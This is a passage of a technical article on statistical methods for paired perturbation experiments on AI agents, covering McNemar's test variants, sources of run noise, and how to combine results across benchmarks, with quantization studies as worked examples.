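# Statistical inference for paired perturbation experiments on stochastic AI agents

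## What a paired perturbation experiment on an agent measures

A paired perturbation experiment tests whether a change to an AI agent, or to the conditions it works under, alters how often the agent succeeds. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line, reading the results and deciding what to do next. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides an agent into a prompt, a set of tools, a model with its sampling settings, and the orchestration logic that controls the order of steps. The evaluator changes one of these parts, or something in the agent's surroundings, holds the rest fixed and runs the same tasks again. The purpose is usually practical, such as finding out whether a lower-precision numerical format has damaged the model or whether rewording an instruction matters.

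The experiment compares two conditions, called arms. Nothing is changed in the baseline arm, and the perturbed arm includes the change being tested. A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one task in one arm. When the run ends, a grader marks it as a pass or a fail. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a simple rule, a person or another language model. A baseline run and a perturbed run of the same task form a pair.

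Using the same tasks in both arms keeps task difficulty out of the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with exams. If model A scores 50% on this year's exam and model B scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The same ten-point gap is stronger evidence that B is better when both models take the same exam, because neither had easier questions.

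Both arms of a pair must run the same task and differ only in the perturbation. The task includes the repository version, installed dependencies, permissions, time limits and scoring rules. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one arm received a transformed copy of a code repository and the other the original. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the agents would have faced different tasks, even though the task labels matched.

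### Four transition cells

In an experiment with 100 tasks and one run per task in each arm, each pair of runs falls into one of four transition cells, defined by its baseline and perturbed outcomes.

| | Perturbed run passes | Perturbed run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline run passes | 50 | 12 (broken) | 62 |
| Baseline run fails | 5 (rescued) | 33 | 38 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Twelve pairs went from pass to fail (broken), and five went from fail to pass (rescued). These 17 discordant pairs give a flip rate of 17%. The success rate fell from 62% to 55%, a net effect of −7 percentage points.

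The 83 pairs that did not flip contribute nothing to the net effect, which is (5 − 12)/100, or −7 percentage points. Seven broken pairs and none rescued would give the same net effect, and so would 40 broken and 33 rescued, although that change is far more disruptive. The two success rates alone do not show which of these happened. Jarmak cites a study by Tank and Nama (2026), which compared agents with and without written procedural skills over nearly 6,000 runs of office-automation tasks. The best skills outperformed the others mainly by causing fewer regressions, which the net change in success did not show.

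### One draw from each success probability

If the agent attempted one of these tasks a thousand times in the baseline arm, the fraction it passed would be close to its success probability on that task, $p_0$. The perturbed arm has its own probability for the same task, $p_1$, and the perturbation's effect on the task is $p_1 - p_0$. We cannot observe this effect directly, because a single run yields only a pass or a fail. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the same idea as an equation in which the score on a question equals a fixed mean for that question plus a random part that averages zero.

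If the two runs of a pair are independent, the chances of the two kinds of flip follow by multiplication:

$$P(\text{broken}) = p_0(1-p_1), \qquad P(\text{rescued}) = (1-p_0)\,p_1.$$

The probability of a rescue minus the probability of a break is $p_1 - p_0$, so the net effect is an unbiased estimate of the average change in success probability, even with one run per task. The flip rate adds the two probabilities instead, so it can be much larger than the net effect. A task with $p_0 = 0.7$ and $p_1 = 0.6$ breaks 28% of the time and is rescued 18% of the time, so it flips in 46% of pairs although its success probability drops by only ten points. A task with a success probability of 0.5 in both arms flips in half of all pairs, even though the perturbation has no effect on it.

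Very different agents could therefore produce the table above. One agent might always pass 42 of the tasks, always fail 24, and pass the remaining 34 half the time, in both arms. On average, 17 tasks would flip, about 50 would pass twice, and about 33 would fail twice. For this agent, the perturbation has no effect, and the split of 12 to 5 is due to chance. Another agent might never vary between runs. In that case, the perturbation really did break 12 tasks and rescue 5, and repeating the whole experiment would reproduce the table exactly. One run per arm cannot distinguish these two agents. A rerun control, a second baseline run of the same tasks with nothing changed, would distinguish them because it would produce about 17 flips for the first agent and none for the second.

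Jarmak encountered this run-to-run variation when comparing two configurations on a family of five coding tasks, scored with partial credit. After one run each, the first configuration led by 0.054 overall and by 0.300 on one task. After three runs each, the overall gap shrank to 0.0035 and the gap on that task fell to exactly zero, because the apparent advantage had come from one unusually low baseline score.

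### Sources of randomness, and what a shared seed can match

Variation between runs of the same task in the same arm is run noise. It has several causes, the most obvious of which is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is; at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. An evaluator can give both arms the same seed, hoping that chance will affect them in the same way.

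*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of a shared seed when comparing different models. The reasoning should carry over to a reworded prompt, which also changes the next-token probabilities. A shared seed doesn't change either arm's success rate, but it does change which outcomes occur together. In the paper's simplest case, there are two possible one-token answers and the sampler is stable, meaning that making the token it picked more probable would not change its pick. The task with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 would then break 10% of the time and never be rescued, compared with 28% and 18% under independent draws. The net effect is ten points either way, but the flip rate drops from 46% to 10%. A flip rate therefore means little unless the evaluator reports how the runs were seeded.

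Much of the benefit of sharing random numbers may not carry over to agents. On multiple-choice computer science questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare two small Llama models at the same accuracy, and up to 75% fewer for models that were closer still. The benefit disappeared for very different models. The answers to these questions were single letters. The paper also covers grade-school mathematics and short programs, but none of these tasks resembles an agent making dozens of tool calls. Once the two arms have written different text, the same random numbers apply to different choices. Wang calls seed-fixing brittle and says it works only on the exact same model, which is probably a better guide to long agent runs than the savings on short tasks.

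Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw of tokens, but the output can still vary between runs. Computers round their numbers, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits, and the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers depends on how the system is set up. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. In 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In one answer, "know" had a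 probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that word on.

Rounding makes output vary between runs only if the order of operations varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI lab Thinking Machines, notes that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns identical bits every time, so parallel hardware is only part of the explanation. Willison (2025) quotes its main finding, which is that the load on the server varies and the batch size varies with it. Someone using a hosted model can't control how many requests other customers send, and setting a seed doesn't remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the model-serving program SGLang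 that makes output repeatable, even above temperature zero if each request carries a seed, at an average slowdown of about 34%. Rerunning the baseline in this mode yields no flips, but that does not prove that the meaning of a perturbation caused the flips seen in the experiment, because even a stray space in the prompt may tip a near-tie and send the agent down another path.

Agents magnify such differences because each step feeds the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, followed two temperature-zero runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from the web framework Django. The runs agreed for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began a plan to search for a certain class and the other a plan to check the source code. The first then searched a single file, put its new method in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory,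 found the right place and passed. If one of them had been a perturbed run, they would have added a discordant pair to the table.

The environment also varies between runs. A command may time out in one run and finish in the next, and a live web page may change between them. A seed given to the model does not control the network or the clock, so the evaluator uses a snapshot to restore the same files and software before every run. In some benchmarks, a second language model plays the agent's customer. This simulated user samples its replies too, so it needs its own seed, and even with a seed it will reply differently once the agent has phrased a question differently.

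The last source of noise is the grader. Corvelo Benz and colleagues model scoring noise separately from text-generation noise. The scoring term drops out when a fixed rule compares the output with a known answer, but remains when a person or a language model judges the output. If the judge is noisy, an evaluator can have it grade every run several times, which costs much less than rerunning the agent.

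The evaluator should do any matching before seeing results. Jarmak warns that the first attempt in one arm should be paired with the first attempt in the other only if the two share their random conditions by design, and that choosing partners after seeing the outcomes biases the comparison. Using one seed everywhere makes the estimate precise about one arbitrary setting, when the evaluator usually wants the average over many. It is better to vary the seeds between repeats and share them between arms where possible.

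### Standard error, interval and p-value

The −7 in the running example is an estimate, and repeating the experiment would give a different number. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, defined as the standard deviation of the estimate over imagined repetitions. Miller computes it for paired data from the per-task differences, which here are −1 for a broken pair, +1 for a rescued pair and 0 for the rest. Their standard deviation is 0.41, and dividing it by the square root of 100, the number of tasks, gives a standard error of 0.041, or 4.1 points.

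A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual version extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so in the example it runs from −15 to +1. If the evaluator had used 100 tasks in one arm and 100 unrelated tasks in the other, with the same success rates, the standard error would have been 7.0 points and the interval would have run from −21 to +7. Pairing reduces the standard error when tasks that are hard in one arm tend to be hard in the other. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two arms' variances minus twice their covariance, and shared difficulty makes the covariance positive.

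A null hypothesis is the claim under test, usually that the perturbation has no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that claim were true. If the perturbation changed nothing, each of the 17 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 in either direction would occur about 14% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and it gives p = 0.14, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. This does not mean there is a 14% chance that the perturbation is harmless. Nor is it evidence that the perturbation is harmless, because the interval still contains a loss of 15 points.

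### Four questions about one table

"Did the perturbation matter?" can mean at least four things:

1. Did the success probability of any task change?
2. Did the average success probability change on these tasks?
3. Would the average change on new tasks of the same kind?
4. Did the agent become less consistent?

A perturbation can change an agent's success probability on individual tasks without changing the average. Suppose it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 on task A and raises it from 0.3 to 0.7 on task B. The average stays at 0.6, but the agent is now less reliable for someone who depends on tasks of type A. With fifty tasks of each type and independent runs, the evaluator should expect 27 broken pairs and 27 rescued ones, which gives a net effect of zero and a nonsignificant p-value. The change still shows up in the number of flips, with 54 expected here against 30 if the perturbation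 had no effect. To use that difference, the evaluator needs a rerun control or enough runs per task to estimate each probability.

For the agent that never varies, the net effect on its 100 tasks is exactly −7, with no uncertainty, because every rerun gives the same table. The next 100 tasks might not show a loss, since this batch may happen to contain more fragile tasks. This uncertainty, which arises because the tasks are a sample from a wider set, is called task sampling error. Wang gives a similar example with 100 true-or-false questions, where one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if both models answer without any randomness, the second is not reliably better, because a score varies by about 5 questions depending on which ones happen to be in the test.

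Both Miller and Wang split the variance accordingly. For the difference between two independent runs of a randomly chosen task it comes to

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_1 - p_0) + \operatorname{E}\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big],$$

where the variance and the average run over tasks. The first term produces task sampling error and the second is run noise. For the jittery agent of the earlier story the terms are 0 and 0.17. For the agent that never varies they are about 0.17 and 0. The totals are practically equal, which is why both lead to a standard error of 4.1 points, and that is the right figure for new tasks in either case. For the fixed 100 tasks only run noise counts, so the right figure is 4.1 for the jittery agent and zero for the other. More runs per task shrink run noise. Task sampling error shrinks only with more tasks.

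The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed questions, and generalized accuracy is accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and the usual standard error formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

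The right target depends on the decision. Wang would restrict attention to the fixed questions only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with a published question list or a handful of important open problems. A company that reruns its own customers' workflows before each release is arguably another such case, since it has to keep those workflows working. Most published claims are about agents in general and need the wider interval. That interval assumes, as Miller does, that the questions are random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, but benchmark builders collect what they can find and grade. If the collection is unrepresentative, the interval describes a different population from the one the claim is about, and neither more tasks from the same source nor more runs will fix that.

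An agent's consistency is how similar its results are across repeated runs of the same task. Suppose the agent always passes task C and always fails task D, and after the perturbation it passes each of them half the time. The average is 50% in both arms, but a user who could rely on the agent for task C no longer can. Bjarnason and colleagues detect this change by measuring the probability that all of k attempts succeed. With three attempts, the average of this probability over C and D falls from 50% to 12.5%. In a response to a NIST draft on benchmark evaluation, Princeton researchers used data from over 500 benchmark runs on 14 models to argue that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy alone does not capture it. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and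 one about logical fallacies, but their answers to the same question varied less on the penguin problems.

A perturbation can also make an agent more consistent without making it better. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature one. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. The average stays at 50% and the run noise disappears, but the success probability changes on nearly every task. With one run per arm, an evaluator would see plenty of flips in both directions and could not distinguish this agent from the one that got worse at task C. Telling them apart requires several runs of each task in both arms.

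## One run per arm: McNemar's test for a degraded model

Many evaluators can run each task only once in each arm. They can't tell from this data which tasks the perturbation changed, but they can tell whether more pairs went from pass to fail than from fail to pass. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. Quinn McNemar published it in 1947 for comparing two percentages from the same sample. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used it in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* to find which compressed language models had lost accuracy.

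### 25,000 questions before and after compression

Quantization makes a language model cheaper to run by storing its numbers in fewer bits, but the rounding can reduce accuracy. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They compared a baseline arm, the original 16-bit model on eight GPUs, with ten perturbed arms, each with one run per question.

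Four of the ten arms should in theory have changed nothing. In one, the team repeated the baseline command. In the other three, they switched the serving software, used one GPU instead of eight, or used an older GPU, the A100. In the remaining six arms, they stored the model's weights or its intermediate results in 8 or 4 bits. The table shows six of the ten arms. Its p-values are one-sided, so only losses count as evidence.

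| Perturbed arm | Broken | Rescued | Flip rate | Net effect (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| A100 GPUs | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| FP8 (8-bit weights and activations) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| KV-FP8 (8-bit cache and attention) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
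| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With no real change to the model, between 1.3% and 2.8% of questions flipped. The highest figure came from the different serving software.

FP8 and KV-FP8 have almost the same flip rate, but only KV-FP8 shows a loss. KV-FP8 keeps the original weights but rounds the key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and performs its attention calculations in 8 bits. It changed 199 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, while the flips under FP8 split almost evenly. Kübler and colleagues compare their test with a rule of thumb from Dutta and colleagues (2024), which treats a flip rate of 5% or more as a sign of damage. Both versions would count as damaged under that rule. An 8-bit version of the larger Llama-3.3 70B would not, because it flipped only 4.2% of questions, yet it lost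 0.61 points (p = 0.00001).

The even split does not prove FP8 harmless. The 95% interval for its effect runs from −0.3 to +0.4 points. To show that a change is harmless, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then show that the interval excludes a loss that large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence bounds.

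In the KV-FP8 arm, a software bug forced the team to run the 5,000 problems of the MATH benchmark on one GPU, while the baseline used eight. On those problems, the arms therefore differed in GPU count as well as KV-cache precision. Excluding MATH leaves 793 broken and 695 rescued pairs, a loss of 0.48 points with a one-sided p of about 0.006. The conclusion still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker.

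Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a loss of only 0.3 points in the KV-FP8 version of the 70B model, with 453 broken and 395 rescued pairs. This is much weaker evidence, because the one-sided p is 0.025, a two-sided test would give about 0.05, and the paper's main table has 17 such comparisons.

These results all come from models answering questions, and outcomes will probably flip more often in long agent runs. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were in MATH, where the model has to write out a solution. There were no flips on four benchmarks that score the model's preference among listed answers. On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, KV-FP8 flipped 7% in the multiple-choice format and 15% when the model had to generate its answer. Agents generate far more text than that, and their benchmarks are far smaller. With 300 tasks and a 9% flip rate, the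 standard error of the net effect would be 1.7 points, too large to detect a loss of 0.79 points. McNemar's test still applies without change, because it uses only pairs of passes and fails.

### From flips to a p-value

Let $P_b$ be the probability that a pair breaks, $P_c$ the probability that it is rescued and $P_d$ the probability that both runs pass. The baseline success rate is $P_b + P_d$ and the perturbed success rate is $P_c + P_d$. The two are equal exactly when $P_b = P_c$, and in that case a pair that flips is equally likely to flip either way. If the pairs are independent, the number of broken pairs among $n$ discordant ones behaves like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin:

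$$P(b = k \mid n) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

The running example has 12 broken and 5 rescued pairs, so $n = 17$. Of the 131,072 equally likely sequences of 17 tosses, 9,402 contain five heads or fewer, which gives a one-sided p of 0.072. Doubling it gives the two-sided p of 0.14 found earlier.

Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided test because they only want to catch models that got worse. This is valid if the evaluator chooses the direction before seeing the data. Rewording a prompt or adding a tool could help or hurt, so most perturbation experiments need the two-sided test.

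McNemar's original version replaces the coin-toss distribution with a normal curve. The count $b$ has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$, so for large $n$

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

follows a standard normal distribution approximately, and $z^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here $z = 7/\sqrt{17} = 1.70$, which gives p = 0.09. Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ first, a step called the continuity correction, and this raises p to 0.15.

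The mid-p version starts from the exact test but counts only half the probability of the observed split. A split of exactly 12 to 5 has probability 0.047 in each direction. Halving both subtracts 0.047 from the exact p-value, which gives a mid-p of 0.096.

| Test on 12 broken and 5 rescued pairs | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.14 |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.15 |
| Mid-p | 0.10 |
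| Chi-squared | 0.09 |
| Unpaired comparison of 62% and 55% | 0.31 |

The exact test gives a larger p than mid-p because flips come in whole numbers. With 16 flips, a 12 to 4 split has an exact p of 0.077 and a 13 to 3 split has 0.021, and no split gives a value in between. An evaluator who rejects below 0.05 therefore raises a false alarm only 2.1% of the time, and misses real effects that a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have caught. Mid-p is 0.049 at 12 to 4, so it rejects there. This raises its false alarm rate for 16 flips to 7.7%, above the intended 5%, but the number of flips varies between experiments and the rates average out.

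Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false alarm rate of each version of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, while mid-p averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The plain chi-squared test exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test or the continuity correction in any situation. In one of their examples, a cancer trial with 161 patients, 22 patients changed status, 16 in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact p was 0.053 and the mid-p was 0.035, so whether the result was significant at the 5% level depended on the version used.

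Papers on agents often choose the exact test anyway. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) justifies this choice with a common rule of thumb that the chi-squared approximation needs about 25 discordant pairs. The calculations by Fagerland and colleagues suggest that this rule is stricter than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small AI evaluations of 15 to 100 items and also settled on mid-p. Mid-p is a sensible default, but the exact test is better when someone needs a guarantee that the false alarm rate stays below 5% and can accept missing more real effects.

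### What the agreeing pairs are for

The 50 pairs that passed twice and the 33 that failed twice appear in none of these formulas. They carry no information about the direction of the effect, because the two success rates are equal whether the perturbation breaks as many tasks as it rescues or changes no outcomes. But they do affect its size. If the evaluator added 900 easy tasks that the agent always passes in both arms, the test would still compare 12 with 5 and return a p-value of 0.14, but the net effect would shrink from −7 points to −0.7. A McNemar p-value should therefore be reported with the net effect, calculated over all pairs.

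Kübler and colleagues use this to save computing time. They ran the baseline model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a low temperature and found that nearly half the questions never changed outcome. The remaining questions contained 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that 4-bit weights caused on the full set, and 1,662 of the 1,864 that KV-FP8 caused. The saving would be attractive for agents, whose runs take more computing time. But the discarded tasks include some that the agent always passes, and a company testing a release wants to know if a perturbation breaks those. Trimming is therefore better suited to detecting small, diffuse damage than a new, severe fault.

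### Paired and unpaired standard errors

The unpaired test in the table gives p = 0.31 because it treats the two success rates as if they came from different tasks. It adds the two arms' variances, 0.62 × 0.38 and 0.55 × 0.45, to get 0.483 per task. The variance of the paired difference is

$$P_b + P_c - (P_b - P_c)^2,$$

which comes to 0.17 − 0.0049, or 0.165. The gap between 0.483 and 0.165 comes from shared difficulty: half the tasks passed in both arms, whereas independent outcomes with the same success rates would have produced only 34%.

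If the success rates are equal, the subtracted square is zero and the variance equals the flip rate. A low flip rate therefore makes a small loss easier to detect. The 70B model's loss of 0.29 points gave p = 0.025 with 4.2% of questions flipping. With 9% flipping, the same loss on the same number of questions would have given p ≈ 0.09. For KV-FP8 in the 8B model, pairing cut the standard error from 0.44 points to 0.19 and gave p = 0.00002. An unpaired analysis would have given p ≈ 0.04.

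Pairing helps more when the two arms are more alike. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, so pairing removes about half of the unpaired variance. On the 164 programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark, two models near 50% would need to differ by about 11 points for significance in an unpaired test and by about 8 in a paired one. Kübler and colleagues gained more than this because a compressed model is more like its original than two separately trained models are like each other. At the other extreme, if every task had the same success probability and the runs were independent, knowing the task would not help predict a run's outcome, and pairing would gain nothing.

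The usual 95% interval, which is −15.0 to +1.0 points for the running example, is slightly too narrow for small samples. Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's adjustment, which adds one imaginary broken pair and one imaginary rescued pair before computing the interval in the usual way. With 13 broken and 6 rescued pairs out of 102, the adjusted interval is −15.1 to +1.4 points.

Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap, in which they resample the tasks with replacement thousands of times and take the interval from the spread of the results. Wang shows algebraically that the bootstrap agrees with McNemar's test when there are many discordant pairs. But in Arawjo's small-sample simulations, no bootstrap interval for paired pass-or-fail data reached its nominal coverage, even with 100 items.

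### What the test assumes when the agent is random

Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, ran five bug-fixing agents on 300 software issues, with and without an automatically generated account of how the program fails. They analyzed the pairs with McNemar's test, but repeated some of the runs because the test treats each outcome as fixed and so doesn't quantify how much a rerun would differ. This caution is common and easy to misread. The test gives no estimate of run noise, but its p-value does account for that noise when the runs are independent.

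To see why, take one task with success probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$. The chance that its pair is discordant can be split into two parts:

$$p_0(1-p_1) + (1-p_0)p_1 = \big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big] + (p_0-p_1)^2.$$

The bracket is the variance, due to run noise, of the difference between the two outcomes. Summed over all tasks, the left side is the expected number of discordant pairs, and the brackets give the variance of the net count (rescued minus broken) over repetitions of the experiment on the same tasks. McNemar's $z$ divides the net count by the square root of the discordant count, so the square of its denominator already includes, in expectation, all the run-noise variance, plus the sum of $(p_0-p_1)^2$.

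If the perturbation changed no task's success probability, that sum is zero. Each task is then equally likely to break or to be rescued, with probability $p(1-p)$ each, however hard the task is and however erratic the agent, so the coin-toss distribution holds exactly. An agent that flips by chance on half of its tasks will produce many discordant pairs, but it will not produce false alarms more often than the test allows.

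McNemar's test uses the number of flips to estimate the variance of the net count. If individual tasks did change, this estimate is too large for a fixed set of tasks, which makes the test conservative. In the earlier example, 50 tasks fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and 50 rose from 0.3 to 0.7, so the average stayed the same, with 54 flips expected. The variance of the net count is only 38, which is the expected number of flips minus the sum of squared changes, 100 × 0.16 = 16. The large-sample test at a nominal 5% level will therefore declare a change in the average about 2% of the time.

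In the extreme case, an agent never varies between runs, so its loss of seven points on these tasks is certain. McNemar's test still gives p = 0.14, which is the right figure only for inference about new tasks from the same source. Kübler and colleagues make this broader kind of inference. They model the questions as random draws from a population and note that any randomness in the model can count as part of the draw. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorization decisions by agents, instead applies its McNemar p-values only to its own hand-written scenarios.

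The test needs the pairs to be independent of one another. *SudoBench* gives the example of a model that picks up a general habit of refusing from its system prompt, so that many scenarios fail together. Similarly, if an overloaded server slows down while the evaluator is running the perturbed arm, thirty tasks may time out, and the test will count one accident as thirty separate breaks. Alternating between the arms task by task protects against this. The two runs within a pair need not be independent. Sharing a seed between them reduces the number of flips, but if the success probabilities are equal, the remaining flips are still equally likely to go either way.

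No version of the test can identify which flips the perturbation caused. KV-FP8 broke 1,241 questions and rescued 1,042, and the significant result concerns only the excess of 199. Someone looking for a common cause among the broken questions will be reading many that flipped by chance. Kübler and colleagues test only the direction of the flips because, they argue, there is no principled null hypothesis about how many flips occur. That seems too strong, since a rerun control supplies one, namely that the perturbation causes no more flips than rerunning the unchanged model does.

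Repeated runs help with this question and reduce run noise, but Smytzek and colleagues did not need them for their main result. They ran one of their agents, mini-SWE-agent, with the open-weight model Qwen3.5 three times with the diagnosis and three times without. It fixed an average of 198 of the 300 issues with the diagnosis and 118 without, and every run with the diagnosis was significantly better than every run without. Their smaller comparisons were less clear. Removing one type of information from the diagnosis affected 147 issues. Another agent fixed 71 of these without that information and 81 to 85 with the full diagnosis, and no test was significant. Smytzek and colleagues conclude that the experiment can't resolve effects of this size.

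An evaluator who repeats runs must not pool them all in one McNemar table. For the agent that never varies, five repetitions of the running example would give 60 broken and 25 rescued pairs and a p-value of about 0.0002, although the last four repetitions add no information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each task's runs within each arm and take the difference between the arms. They then randomly reverse the sign of each task's difference, repeat this 100,000 times, and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. With a single run per arm, this permutation test gives almost the same p-values as the exact test.

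They applied it to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which answered each question 24 times across three levels of reasoning effort. A plain rerun gave p = 0.76, and quantizing the KV cache to FP8 gave p = 0.39. Cutting the model's context from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered its score by 7 points, with p = 0.00001, the smallest value that 100,000 permutations can produce.

### Combining several benchmarks

The six benchmarks in the main experiment ranged from 541 to 12,032 questions. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach a single verdict on each compressed model across all six.

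The pooled test adds up the broken pairs and the rescued pairs across all benchmarks and treats them as one table. Every question then has equal weight, so the large benchmarks dominate. The maximum-drop test computes $z$ for each benchmark and takes the largest. Since the largest of six values will often look impressive by chance, the p-value comes from simulation: a computer tosses a fair coin for every discordant pair, finds the largest $z$, and repeats this many times. Fisher's method calculates an exact p-value $p_i$ for each of the $T$ benchmarks and combines them as

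$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i,$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with $2T$ degrees of freedom if nothing has changed.

Kübler and colleagues compared the power of the three tests in simulations with up to 20 benchmarks. The pooled test detected the damage most often when 52% of the flips in every benchmark were breaks, because it adds up small losses across benchmarks. The maximum-drop test did best when one benchmark had 58% breaks and the rest had an even split, because the unaffected benchmarks only add noise to a pooled count. Fisher's method ranked second in both cases.

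One of the compressed 8B models, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, shows how far apart they can be on real data.

| Benchmark | Questions | Broken | Rescued | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | 79 | 83 | −0.3 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 17 | 4 | 2.8 |
| IFEval | 541 | 30 | 26 | 0.5 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 303 | 270 | 1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 138 | 163 | −1.4 |
| MuSR | 756 | 10 | 3 | 1.9 |
| All | 25,282 | 577 | 549 | 0.8 |

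The pooled p-value is 0.21. The maximum-drop test gives 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013, mostly because of 21 flips in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests falls below 0.05, so this one counts as degraded. Their rule can raise a false alarm up to 15% of the time, although the rate was lower in simulations. With 17 models in the table, one flag of this strength is not surprising, and a fresh run on GPQA would take little compute and help check it.

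The tests also measure different kinds of damage. The pooled test checks for a fall in accuracy over the whole collection, so gains on one benchmark can offset losses on another. The other two check whether any benchmark got worse. A pruned version of Llama-3.1 8B lost heavily on MATH and MMLU-Pro but improved on MuSR, where 63 answers went from right to wrong and 124 from wrong to right. The pooled test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ and Fisher's method about 10⁻³⁵. Both are highly significant, but with milder damage a model could fail Fisher's test while its overall accuracy was unchanged. That outcome is appropriate if the evaluator wants to protect every type of task, but the pooled test is better for choosing a model on its average performance.

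Wang suggests averaging the $z$ values, weighted by how much each benchmark matters to the person deciding. Gains and losses then cancel, as in the pooled test, but a benchmark does not dominate merely because it is long. With equal weights, the table above gives a combined $z$ of 2.0 and a one-sided p of 0.02. The pooled test gave a p of 0.21 because MMLU-Pro supplies almost half the questions.

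The combined p-value can also depend on how the evaluator groups the tasks. Splitting MMLU-Pro into its subjects would leave the pooled p-value unchanged but alter all the others. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) pooled the benchmarks that share a formal language, tested each group, and then corrected for the number of tests. Agent benchmarks often have natural groups too, such as repositories or customer workflows. When each group has few flips, Fisher's method becomes conservative for the same reason that the exact test does. The evaluator has to choose the grouping and the weights before seeing the results, because trying several combinations and reporting the smallest p-value doesn't control the false alarm rate.

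## 45 scenario pairs and 270 tests: sparse transition cells

Kübler and colleagues counted hundreds of flips in most of their comparisons. Agent benchmarks are much smaller, and splitting one by model and task type can leave a comparison with only two or three discordant pairs, or none. *SudoBench*, the benchmark of authorization decisions, has many such comparisons, and its appendix lists the counts for nearly all of them.

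### Ten models and three kinds of permission

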